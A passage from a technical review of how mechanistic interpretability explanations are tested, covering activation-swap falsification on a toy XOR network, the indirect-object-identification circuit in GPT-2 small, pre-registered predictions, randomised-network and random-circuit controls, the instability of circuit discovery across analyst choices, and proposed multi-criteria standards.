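| Claim | Neuron 1 before the swap | Neuron 1 after the swap | Other variable | Predicted output |
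|---|---|---|---|---|
| It carries q | 1 | 0 | p = 1 | p AND NOT q = 1 |
| It carries r | 0 | 0 | s = 0 | r OR s = 0 |

The network outputs 0, so neuron 1 doesn't carry q. This refutes the first researcher because she said in advance where q was.

If she had claimed only that the network computes q somewhere, she could change her mapping. Suppose the network has an earlier layer whose two neurons copy x and y, and she decides that q is in the neuron that copies x. Replacing that neuron's 1 with a 0 changes the layer's activations from (1, 1) to (0, 1), and the network outputs 1, as algorithm A predicts. Her explanation now fits the result of the swap that should have refuted it, although the network still doesn't compute q.

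The new mapping predicts the wrong output for seven of the twelve swaps between different inputs. For instance, it predicts that copying the same neuron's value from (1, 1) into (0, 0) will leave the output at 0, but the network outputs 1. If she can use any reversible function as her mapping, however, no swap could count against her explanation, because she can build a mapping that passes all twelve, as Sutter and colleagues' triviality theorem would lead us to expect.

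Refitting a mapping is often reasonable, because a first guess about where a network encodes a variable is likely to be wrong. But the refitted mapping is a new hypothesis, and a researcher can't test it on the swaps she used to refit it. She has to commit to the refitted mapping and then try it on swaps she hasn't used.

### What to blame when a prediction fails

The prediction that the output would become 1 depended on algorithm A, on the mapping, which put q in neuron 1, and on the assumption that swapping neuron 1 changes q and nothing else. At least one of these is wrong, but the output doesn't show which. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment in physics never tests one hypothesis by itself, because the prediction also depends on the experimenter's other assumptions.

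Another observation can sometimes narrow down which assumption is wrong. Here, the layer that carries r and s can't carry q, because its activations are the same for (0, 0) and (1, 1). The researcher therefore can't save her claim by moving q to neuron 2 or by choosing a different kind of swap.

Assigning blame is much harder in a language model. The indirect object identification (IOI) task is a good example because its explanation makes a clear prediction about new inputs. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang and colleagues described an algorithm that finds the names in the text, removes any that occur twice and outputs the one that remains. They reasoned that GPT-2 small should have trouble if both names occur twice. For example, a text might mention John and Mary, add a sentence about Mary, and then say that John handed some milk to someone the model has to name.

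| Text | Average lead of the right name over the wrong one | Share of texts where the model prefers the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI sentence | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence repeats the wrong name | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence repeats the right name | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The control in the second row shows that an extra sentence doesn't by itself make the model fail. So the prediction was correct about the kind of input that causes errors. But the algorithm, taken literally, removes both names from the last kind of text, leaving none to choose from. The model should then be wrong about half the time, but it was wrong considerably less often.

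In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) investigated this mismatch with 200 texts of each kind. When both names occurred twice, the right name led by 2.12 on average in the full model, which gives it about 89% of the two names' combined probability. They then ran the IOI circuit alone, replacing everything outside it with averages. If the circuit implemented the algorithm, it should have failed, but the right name led by 2.72, more than in the full model. With a third mention of the right name, the lead was 3.17 in the circuit and 1.23 in the full model.

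Nainani and colleagues traced the problem to several parts of the explanation:

- The intervention gave the circuit the answer. Averaging out everything else left the second mention of the wrong name as the only word that could reach the heads that detect duplicates, so those heads always marked the wrong name for removal. The full model doesn't work this way.
- The circuit lacked some connections. Adding ten from the second mention of the right name reduced the circuit's lead to 1.62, or about 77% of the full model's.
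- The algorithm doesn't say what happens when both names are duplicates. The model does better when the right name comes first, and one head attends mainly to whichever name came first, but Nainani and colleagues leave a full account of the choice to future work.

The failed prediction counts against only part of the explanation. All 26 heads in the original circuit were also in the new one, and most kept their earlier roles, but the three-step algorithm is at best true of the original kind of sentence.

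One of Wang and colleagues' own predictions failed. They had identified heads that copy the right name to the output, so disabling all of them should have badly damaged performance, but the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%. They then found other heads that took over, and added eight of these "backup" heads to the circuit.

A critic could call this amendment an excuse. The usual test is whether the amended explanation makes new predictions that could fail. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to compensate because it was trained with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network. If so, similar models trained without dropout should compensate less, which researchers can check. Only listing the heads that took over would not have made the explanation easier to refute.

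### Commitments that limit the excuses

A researcher can prevent many of these disputes by deciding in advance what she won't revise. The most useful commitments are the site and the kind of map, the replacement values for the intervention, the inputs the claim covers, and the result that would count as failure. *FlyHack* (2026), which studied a network constrained by the wiring of a fly's visual system, found that the measured importance of parts depended on the intervention, and that circuits differed between trained copies of the network. It recommends that researchers specify the model family, intervention, circuit representation and trained network for which a mechanistic claim holds.

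A researcher also needs a rule for deciding when an experiment is invalid. Otherwise she might dismiss an intervention as faulty when the result contradicts her explanation and accept it when the result supports her explanation. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules language models retain during training, labels each registered prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable. A prediction is unscoreable if the measurement or intervention fails its own validity check, and it can't later be relabeled as passed or failed. The study also registered seven results that would refute a group of predictions, and two of those results occurred.

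Setting a threshold in advance makes it harder to present a close result as a success. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), a language model's accuracy rose by 6.4 percentage points on variants of some maths problems. The plan required a gain of 8.25 points, so the paper reports the result as unclear.

Researchers use "pre-registered" for records of very different quality. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), it means a local file with a timestamp and a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. The paper acknowledges that this isn't a third-party registry. A hash can show that the file hasn't changed since the hash was published, but outsiders have to trust the researchers about any earlier date. A public record that someone else controls is better evidence of the date.

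A record is also more credible if it contains failures. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of merging models, kept every version of its plan in full and gave a confidence level for each of fourteen predictions. Seven held, four failed and three had mixed results. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) fixed its decision rule before analysing features of the language model Gemma, then reported a result opposite to its prediction.

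### Pass marks for an explanation of a whole network

Most of these records concern single predictions, but McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set numerical pass marks for an explanation of an entire network. McCann, an independent researcher, trained a transformer with 104,448 parameters to track nested brackets of three types. According to the explanation, one attention head counts how deeply the brackets are nested, another matches closing brackets to opening ones, and a later head records whether an error has occurred.

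McCann applied the marks to this network and to four others with the same input and output weights but different random initial values for their other weights.

| What the mark tests | Pass mark | Explained network | Four other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: divergence from the explanation's output probabilities | below 0.0001 | 0.000174 | three passed, one missed |
| Weights: largest mean squared difference after alignment | below 0.001 | 0 | 0.264 to 0.298 |
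| Causal effects: correlation between predicted and measured effects of changing a component | above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
| Importance: correlation between predicted and measured losses from removing a component | above 0.99 | 0.9997 | 0.52 to 0.69 |

The three passes in the third column are not evidence for the explanation, as McCann acknowledges. The detailed version of the explanation was the trained network itself with labels on its parts, so the weights had to match. The effects of changing or removing components were predicted using integrated gradients, which mathematically must give the measured effects, apart from a small numerical error. The explanation could have missed only the behavioural mark on this network. It missed that mark by a factor of 1.74, and McCann reported this without loosening the mark.

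McCann calls the marks pre-registered and refers to an earlier position piece for the original plan, but doesn't cite a public registry. The plan also changed in ways that affected what the marks meant. It originally used attribution patching to predict causal effects, but on five trained networks that method's correlations ranged from −0.63 to 0.59, below the required 0.99, so McCann replaced it with integrated gradients. McCann also replaced an independently written version of the algorithm with the labelled network, and used 10 million samples instead of 100 million. McCann discloses all of these changes, and had good reasons for some of them. But keeping the 0.99 threshold doesn't make a test risky if the researcher can switch to a method that is certain to pass.

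The comparison with the other four networks was a more serious test. They behaved almost identically to the first network, but predictions based on its components matched theirs poorly. The last two marks in this comparison were the same measurement, so the table shows only one causal failure for each network.

McCann then proposed that the networks store the same information in rotated coordinates. After McCann fitted a rotation to one batch of activations, a sparse autoencoder from one network could reconstruct another network's activations almost as well as its own network's. This is good evidence that the activations are related by a rotation. However, it doesn't show that the predictions about components would succeed once the rotation is applied, so the rotation only partly explains the failure that prompted the proposal.

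### Three mechanisms that predict three different words

A swap can test several explanations of a language model at once if each predicts a different word. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) used this kind of test to study how models answer questions about lists of pairs. Earlier studies had concluded that a model finds the queried item's position in the list and then retrieves its partner from that position. The evidence was good for lists of two or three pairs but weaker for longer ones.

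Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared this positional mechanism with two alternatives. In the lexical mechanism, the model carries forward the queried item and retrieves whatever is paired with it. In the reflexive mechanism, the model carries forward a pointer to the answer itself.

For example, suppose the original text pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks what Tim loves. A second text pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers copy the activations at the last token of the second text into the model's run on the original text.

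| If the copied activations carry | The model should answer |
|---|---|
| the position "second" | jam |
| the name "Ann" | ale |
| a pointer to "pie" | pie |
| nothing relevant | tea |

They ran such swaps on nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In the smallest Gemma model they tested, with lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism correctly predicted the new answer near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. That is better than the 5% expected from picking a group at random, but far too low if the positional mechanism were the only one. Some of the other answers matched the lexical and reflexive predictions, and many of the rest came from groups near the predicted position.

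This is strong evidence that the positional mechanism operates at the ends of the list but is not a complete explanation. The positional prediction followed from an account that other researchers had already published, so it could not easily have been adjusted to fit the results.

The evidence for the reflexive mechanism is less direct. "Pie" is also the correct answer to the second text, so the swap might have copied a finished answer instead of a pointer. Using an original text that doesn't contain "pie" could distinguish the two, because a finished answer could still appear but a pointer would have nothing to point to. Gur-Arieh and colleagues recognise the problem and report a separate experiment that supports the reflexive mechanism.

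They also built a model that combines all three mechanisms, and its predicted probabilities for the next word agreed 95% with the language model's. They had fitted the weights of the three mechanisms to swaps of this kind, so this figure is less impressive than it looks. The combined model also worked on much longer texts with other material between the groups, which is better evidence that it captures something general.

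### Predicting behaviour without knowing the mechanism

A correct account of a model's behaviour may be enough to make a successful prediction. Someone who had noticed that GPT-2 small tends to avoid repeated names could have predicted its trouble with two repeated names without knowing anything about its attention heads. Wang and colleagues concede that people could have found their examples without the circuit. *The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge* (2025), which describes a competition to predict the brain's responses to films, says more generally that better prediction doesn't necessarily bring better explanation, although a good explanation should predict well.

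The objection is correct about predictions of ordinary outputs. A table with four rows predicts the XOR network's output for every possible input but contains no information about its neurons. Unfamiliar inputs make prediction harder, but a good enough theory of a network's behaviour could still predict the outputs correctly.

Internal evidence can still improve predictions about new inputs. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Huang and colleagues used variables located inside language models to predict whether the models would answer unusual versions of a task correctly. In one task, a model has to say whether a price lies between two numbers, and an unusual version might give the price in Turkish lira. The located variables helped in cases where other prediction methods could fail. Geiger and colleagues argue that this works only if the mapping follows how the network processes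 inputs. A contrived mapping is unlikely to assign the right values when the inputs change. Success on new inputs is therefore indirect evidence for a mapping, though activations that merely correlate with correct answers could also predict successfully.

A prediction directly tests the mechanism when explanations that agree about every ordinary output disagree about the predicted result, which may be a value inside the model. Lee and colleagues imagine a model that translates English into Spanish, in which a certain neuron makes the model choose the masculine article "el". In the training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so the neuron might represent either "doctor" or "male". A sentence about a male nurse would show which, because the neuron should be active only if it represents "male". The difference matters because a model that uses "doctor" to choose the masculine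 form is inferring gender from profession.

The prediction may also be about an intervention, as in the XOR swap and the experiment with Ann and Tim. A theory of ordinary behaviour doesn't cover what happens when someone copies activations from one run into another. But the prediction may still succeed because of the map rather than the mechanism. In Sutter, Yao and colleagues' experiment on sentiment, a map that falsely linked topic to sentiment still controlled the answer for words that weren't in the map's training data.

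To guard against this, a researcher can also predict what will happen when she removes the supposed variable without replacing it. The supposed carry variable in the same researchers' addition experiment did badly on this test because removing it hardly lowered the model's accuracy.

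## How often the tests accept a wrong explanation

A high score or a successful prediction is weak evidence for an explanation if a wrong explanation would usually have done just as well. To judge how strong the evidence is, researchers need to know how often correct explanations pass the test and how often wrong ones do, but they seldom know the second rate.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose researchers propose 1,000 explanations, of which 100 (10%) are correct, and that correct explanations pass a test 95% of the time. The table compares a weak test, which wrong explanations pass 80% of the time, with a demanding one, which they pass 5% of the time.

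| | Weak test | Demanding test |
|---|---|---|
| Correct explanations that pass | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Wrong explanations that pass | 720 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Share of passing explanations that are correct | 95 of 815, or 12% | 95 of 140, or 68% |

Passing the weak test raises the probability that an explanation is correct from 10% to only about 12%. Even if all 100 correct explanations passed, the figure would still be about 12%, because it depends almost entirely on how often the test rejects wrong explanations.

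Searching through many candidates makes it more likely that a wrong explanation will pass. If a researcher tries 20 wrong explanations, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. Makou and colleagues did so when they compared circuits for common and rare words, and 38 of their 160 tests of how the circuits functioned remained significant. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in statistics, suggests developing such corrections for researchers who screen thousands of neurons. These corrections are harder to apply to distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a rotation continuously and so has no fixed number of candidates. Researchers using DAS can instead repeat the whole search on a control and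 see how well the search does there.

The rate also depends on which wrong explanations are tested. The false explanation of the XOR network, which places q in neuron 1, agreed with the network on six of the twelve swaps between different inputs. A test that uses one of these swaps, chosen at random, accepts this explanation half the time, and a test that uses three accepts it 9% of the time. But the false claim that h1 and h2 in the hierarchical equality network hold the exact inputs passed all 256 swaps, so adding swaps would never expose it. An error rate therefore means little unless researchers also describe the wrong explanations they used to measure it.

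### Untrained networks as a control

The simplest way to get a wrong explanation is to study a system that has no mechanism of the claimed kind. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found areas of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had deliberately made many comparisons without correcting for how many they made.

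A neural network makes this kind of null control cheap, because anyone can randomise its weights and run the same analysis again. The paper turns the comparison into a formal test. If the explanation of the trained network scores T, and the researcher repeats the analysis on B randomised networks, then

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least T) / (B + 1).

Randomised networks would produce a p of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. If none of 100 randomised networks reaches T, p is about 0.01, and it would still be below 0.05 with only 20.

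The paper tried this on probes. In BERT, an older language model from Google, probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing at every layer, but they didn't do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, beat those on the randomised copies only in the middle layers. A random network still passes on information about which words it received, and a word like "terrible" is itself strong evidence that a review is negative. The other layers may well contain information about parts of speech, as the paper points out, but a probe's success there isn't evidence that training produced that information.

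A third experiment used a milder control, which kept the trained word embeddings of Pythia-160M and randomised the layers after them. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the model's activations. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones and were clearly ahead by the last layers, though by much less than a comparison with guessing would have suggested. This control tested whether the later layers added anything, which is usually closer to what a mechanistic explanation claims. Randomising the embeddings as well would have tested whether training mattered at all.

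Causal tests can also fail this kind of control, as the perfect alignment scores on untrained Pythia models showed. The usual scores for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can fail it too. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of them with random weights. They had a language model describe each feature in words, then tested whether it could use the description to pick out the words that activate the feature. In the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones.

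The score fell nearly to chance when Heap and colleagues replaced every word's embedding with random noise, so it does measure something. They suggest that text already has the structure an SAE is designed to find, since any passage involves only a few of the many possible concepts, and that a random network largely preserves this structure. The score missed that features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of words, while those in random models still responded to only one word or a few. Measuring this difference would better test whether a feature reflects learned computation.

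In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the explanation instead of the network. They trained SAEs on language models as usual, except that they kept some of each SAE's weights at or near their random starting values. If the standard scores measure how well an SAE finds the model's real features, these baselines should have scored much worse than fully trained SAEs.

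| Score | Fully trained SAEs | Partly random SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Describing features in words | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Matching single features to known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Using features to make targeted changes to the model's answers | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row is the most worrying because it is a causal test and the trained SAEs had no advantage on it. However, one of the three baselines is less random than it sounds. Each of its directions can move as long as its cosine similarity to its starting direction stays at or above 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). A direction at this limit can have a similarity of 0.6 to something learned in training. Two random directions in that layer of Gemma-2-2B, one of the models used, typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so this baseline can learn a lot. Success by the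 two baselines with fully frozen parts is better evidence that a score is easy to achieve.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that beating such controls is a minimal requirement for an explanation. The controls show how often the method finds a mechanism where there is none, but not how often it picks the wrong mechanism in a network that has one, which was the problem with algorithms A and B.

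### Comparing circuits with random ones

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested whether a published circuit reproduces the model's behaviour more faithfully than at least 90% of 100 random circuits. They built each random circuit from random paths between the input and the output.

The study covered six circuits, four that other researchers had found in trained transformers and two that came from known programs. All four discovered circuits did well on this test when the random circuits were of moderate size. Two circuits from GPT-2 small, one for indirect object identification (IOI) and one for picking a year later than the year in the prompt, did well even when the random circuits were 90% as large as the whole model.

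Shi and colleagues also ran three stricter tests:

- *Equivalence*: on a random input, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to score higher than the other.
- *Independence*: once the circuit is disabled, the performance of the rest of the model is unrelated to that of the full model.
- *Minimality*: no connection in the circuit matters as little as a connection added at random.

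The two circuits from known programs passed all three tests. The IOI and later-year circuits passed none, and Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the IOI circuit and 50% from the later-year circuit with little effect on faithfulness. A circuit for continuing repeated text passed independence and minimality, and one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. These last two circuits came from very small models. The study is now mainly of historical interest, but it was an early attempt to create tests that a circuit could fail.

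A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when the data show no clear difference, so passing is easier in a study with few inputs. Suppose a circuit does worse than the model on 70% of inputs, while the test allows anything from 40% to 60%. At the usual 5% significance level, a test on 20 inputs would reject this circuit only about 11% of the time, while a test on 200 inputs would reject it about 90% of the time. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their tests miss such differences, so a pass on either test is hard to interpret. The two circuits from known programs show that correct circuits can pass, which is relevant to the 95% in the example above but not to the 80% or the 5%.

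*Explanation Multiplicity*, a later paper, shows how easy random circuits are to beat. It reports that GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its parts, so two random circuits of 200 connections would share on average only 0.3% of their combined connections. The circuits in that study shared 14% on average, about 45 times as much, but two circuits with so little in common can hardly both be *the* circuit for a task. Random circuits are useful for catching a method that finds nothing. But a nearly correct circuit, or a circuit described as running the wrong algorithm, would beat them just as easily as the correct one would.

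### Networks with a built-in mechanism

The most direct way to measure a test's error rate is to take a network whose mechanism is already known, run the test on correct and incorrect explanations of it, and count how many of each pass. The earlier examples used the small XOR network for this purpose. For transformers, researchers can use Tracr, a compiler by David Lindner and colleagues that turns a program written in a simple language into transformer weights that carry out the program's steps. Shi and colleagues' two known circuits came from Tracr. One reverses a sequence, and the other computes the share of tokens in a sequence that are the letter x.

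Compiled weights differ greatly from those that training normally produces, so *InterpBench* (2024) used Tracr's output only as a target. It trained new transformers to respond to activation swaps as the compiled ones do, with each step assigned to a chosen part of the network. It also gave the new networks up to four attention heads per layer, where Tracr usually uses one or two, so that some heads could stay outside the circuit. This produced 85 networks with known circuits, plus one trained on a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

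Attempts to build a known mechanism into a network often fail. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) tried to add networks for 30 more programs by the same procedure. After training, 21 of the networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs, and one program took too long to compile, which left eight. Excluding the failed networks was right because their mechanisms were no longer known. But the remaining networks are probably skewed towards programs that are easy to build in, so an error rate measured on them may not apply to harder ones.

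Even a network successfully trained to implement a known program may be easier to explain than an ordinary language model. Because the program was written first, a short, readable explanation is bound to fit, and each step has a definite location. The IOI model in *InterpBench* has 24 attention heads, while GPT-2 small has 144, including backup heads. A learned network may also spread one variable over many neurons, use one neuron for several variables, or solve a task with a mixture of rules that nobody would write as a program. The evaluation is also partly circular, because *InterpBench* uses activation swaps to train its networks to follow the chosen mechanisms, and swaps are among the tests being examined. The locations are fixed in advance, so the match can't come from a flexible alignment map, but a network could still respond correctly to the swaps used in training and compute differently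 in other cases. A method that fails on these networks is unlikely to be reliable on harder ones, but success on them is much weaker evidence that a method is reliable.

Researchers can also build in known features instead of a known circuit. In their other experiment, Korznikov and colleagues trained four kinds of SAE on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of which were active at a time. When every direction was equally common, the first condition they tested, three kinds accounted for roughly two thirds of the variation but found almost none of the directions; one recovered only 3. The fourth, which allows a fixed number of features to be active on each input, recovered 99.9%.

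When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, all four kinds of SAE accounted for about 71% of the variation. The best recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. So an SAE can get a respectable reconstruction score and still miss almost every true feature. The activations were artificial, and real ones may have more structure for an SAE to use. But because the true directions were known, the experiment could directly measure how many a method missed despite scoring well, which is impossible on a model whose true features are unknown.

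Current benchmarks depend less on built-in mechanisms. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compared methods on four tasks and five models. The best methods for finding circuits either estimated each connection's effect from gradients or learned which connections to keep. DAS was best at locating variables, and features from SAEs were no better than single neurons. In a competition based on this benchmark, the biggest improvements in locating variables came from methods that used non-linear functions (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025).

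Those improvements are hard to assess because of how the competition scored methods. It rated a circuit by its faithfulness at a range of sizes, and a variable by whether intervening on it changed the model's behaviour as expected. Wrong explanations can pass both kinds of test. More flexible methods make this easier, as with the suspicious carry variable, which came from a task in this benchmark. Ranking methods by these scores helps people choose between methods, but it doesn't estimate how often a high-scoring explanation is false.

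### How much depends on the analyst

In most studies a single team chooses the method, the settings and the data. If equally reasonable choices lead to incompatible explanations, most of those explanations must be wrong, even if nobody can tell which. Disagreement between analysts therefore gives a rough estimate of the error rate when the true mechanism is unknown.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the IOI circuit with different kinds of ablation. The circuit's faithfulness score changed when they disabled individual connections instead of whole components. It was lower when they replaced activations with values from another input instead of an average, and it rose with the number of examples used to compute the average. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning that the circuit alone gave the right name a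 larger lead over the wrong one than the full model did. They concluded that researchers using another method might have found a different circuit, and hence a different algorithm.

The circuit a search finds also depends on the choice of examples. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated circuit searches on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, drawn from the original examples with replacement. They compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.56 across three tasks and three language models. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index is above 0.8. Two circuits of 100 connections each exceed 0.8 if they share at least 89.

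Part of the instability arises because a connection's effect varies between inputs. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of the exact effect was about half the mean, so averaging over 100 inputs reduces the uncertainty to about 5% of the mean. But exact effects take a lot of compute, so most searches use a fast approximation, and its standard deviation was often larger than the mean. The search then keeps only the connections above some cut-off, so a small change in the averages can change which connections it keeps.

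Changing the settings had an even larger effect. In a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama, two groups of settings for the later-year task produced circuits of 28 and 10 connections, with only three connections in common. The first circuit gave a different answer from the full model on 19% of inputs and the second on 20%, so their error rates gave no reason to prefer either. The circuits for IOI overlapped just as little, but they are weaker evidence because they all disagreed with the model on at least 69% of inputs, and a careful analyst would have rejected them.

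*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) showed that some of this variation is avoidable. Its search method adds up a connection's effect in small steps as the input changes, and weights each step by how far the activation moved. Circuits found from different samples of 1,000 sentences overlapped at least as much as with the standard method, and often more, with similar faithfulness. Some extreme scores on individual inputs also turned out to be harmless, because faithfulness is a ratio. If the model's preference for an answer changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.05, the circuit gets a terrible score even though the two changes differ by only 0.04.

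The most thorough study of analysts' choices is *Explanation Multiplicity*, from August 2026. It varied seven choices in the analysis of IOI in GPT-2 small, including the search objective, the type of ablation, the evaluation metric and the cut-off for circuit size. Every option came from a published implementation, and the author registered the plan before the main run. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, describing where in the network the behaviour mainly happens and how widely it is spread.

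Of 15,840 combinations of choices, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the cut-off. Two of these picked at random led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement was that a widely spread mechanism in the early layers produces the behaviour (41%), followed by the statement that a sparse mechanism in the late layers does (28%). Using the same evaluation metric throughout, the most influential single choice, reduced the disagreement only to 59.4%.

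Much of this disagreement comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. When the circuits being compared were the same size and the statement left size out, analysts still disagreed about the part of the network 27% of the time. Random circuits of matched size led to different statements 38% of the time, so the searches did better than random selection. The 27% is an average across sizes. Circuits with 5,000 or more connections always led to the same statement, while smaller ones led to different statements in about 34% to 58% of pairs, depending on their size.

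Circuits that look different can still carry out the same computation, as Makou and colleagues found for theirs. The study checked for this by comparing which prompts each circuit answered correctly. Two circuits agreed on 60% of prompts on average, but two unrelated circuits that are each right on 70% of prompts would agree on 58% by chance. Cohen's kappa was only 0.015, where 0 means chance agreement. The study therefore concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

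This conclusion is stronger than the check supports. A third of the successful combinations produced circuits of 10 connections, and the smallest circuits were right only about 51% of the time. Circuits with accuracy close to chance can't be expected to agree, and few researchers would offer one as an explanation. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time. Two circuits with that accuracy would agree on about 90% of prompts by chance, and these agreed on 92%. The low kappa shows that they made their few mistakes on different prompts, but they could still have reached the right answers in the same way. Swapping activations between the circuits would have been a better test.

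Some of the statements contradict each other whatever the circuits compute, so the main result doesn't depend on this check. It assumes that every published option is defensible, including those that produce the tiny circuits. The result covers only one model and one task, and the author planned to repeat it on Pythia-160M.

### Repeatable and wrong

Analysts who disagree can't all be right, but they can all agree and still be wrong. In the invented model with a backup head, everyone who removes one head at a time will wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use head A. They will get the same result for every sample of sentences and every random seed, so the result would score perfectly on a test of stability. An analyst would discover this bias only by changing the method, for example by holding the backup head at its usual value while removing head A.

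Combining several methods reduces random errors but not an error they all share. In the BlackboxNLP competition, combining methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both worked particularly well for finding circuits. These results are a good reason to prefer stable components when the instability is noise. But if all the methods miss backup heads, their average will too.

An unstable result may still be accurate. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-2 small seems to use different circuits for differently worded sentences about the same task. On subject-verb agreement, the circuits fell into two groups by wording, and they overlapped considerably within each group but hardly at all between groups. Two analysts using wordings from different groups could both be right about their own sentences, and wrong only in claiming to have found the circuit for the whole task. Méloux and colleagues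 also warn that instability alone doesn't prove that several explanations fit the data equally well, because better estimates or more data might remove the instability.

Passing a second test makes an explanation more likely to be correct only if that test can reject wrong explanations that the first one accepted. An explanation that passed the demanding test at the start of this section had a 68% chance of being correct. If a second test has the same pass rates but its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, only about 2 of the 45 wrong explanations that passed the first test would also pass the second, compared with about 90 of the 95 correct ones. An explanation that passes both therefore has about a 98% chance of being correct. If the second test makes the same mistakes as the first, all 45 wrong explanations pass again and the probability stays at 68%, however many laboratories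 repeat the test.

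## Proposed standards that combine several criteria

A second test adds little if it fails in the same ways as the first, so several groups of researchers have proposed standards that require different kinds of evidence. The groups agree that a causal effect on the output isn't enough to establish a mechanism, but they differ on what else is needed. Most don't set a threshold for accepting an explanation.

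### Saying what a part does

*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) objects that many researchers find a neuron or circuit that affects a behaviour and then treat its location as the mechanism. These researchers may never work out what the neuron does, or may map a circuit without breaking it into parts that carry out a sequence of steps.

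The proposed remedy builds on Marr's levels of analysis. Researchers should describe what the system does and why, the algorithm it follows, and the simple operations that make up the algorithm. They should also match each operation to a component. Findings at one level should guide the search at the others. For example, neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits help process speech, but they understood the individual structures much better after proposing the computational steps involved.

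Vilas and colleagues also want researchers to justify the level of detail they choose instead of copying it from earlier studies. Starting with the smallest parts and working upwards still involves assumptions, because researchers must decide which parts to disturb and which behaviours to record. Some neuroscientists hoped that a complete map of the brain's connections would lead to explanations of cognition, but critics think the project delivered far less than it promised.

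Asking for a complete account exposes gaps, but a complete account can still be false. For example, someone could claim that the XOR network running algorithm B instead runs algorithm A, with q in neuron 1 and p in neuron 2. This false claim specifies the task, the steps and a location for each step.

### Use, role and organization

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, divide the path from a location to a mechanism into separate questions:

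- *Object*: does the mechanism operate at the level the researcher is studying, such as single neurons, attention heads or whole populations of neurons?
- *Use*: does the network use the information she found there?
- *Role*: what operation does the part perform?
- *Organization*: how do the parts depend on one another?
- *Invariance*: what stays the same across inputs, training runs and models?

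For each of them, she also has to ask whether another way of measuring would have given a different answer.

The difference between use and role matters because an intervention changes more than its target. Suddenly silencing a certain region of a zebra finch's brain impairs the bird's singing at once, but the bird recovers if the region is permanently destroyed. The sudden change also disrupts circuits further along, so the immediate effect exaggerates what the region itself contributes. In a language model with backup heads, the immediate effect instead understates a component's contribution because the backup heads compensate for its loss. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the amount of compensation varies from one input to another.

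Their example of organization comes from mice that had to wait before making a movement. While a mouse waits, neurons in both halves of a brain area show activity that predicts the movement. Each half might sustain this activity by itself, the two halves might hold redundant copies of it, or they might depend on each other. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity was disrupted but soon recovered. When they silenced both, the activity didn't recover before the wait ended. The results suggest that either half can maintain the activity and that each can restore it in the other. Silencing only one half would not have shown where the recovery came from.

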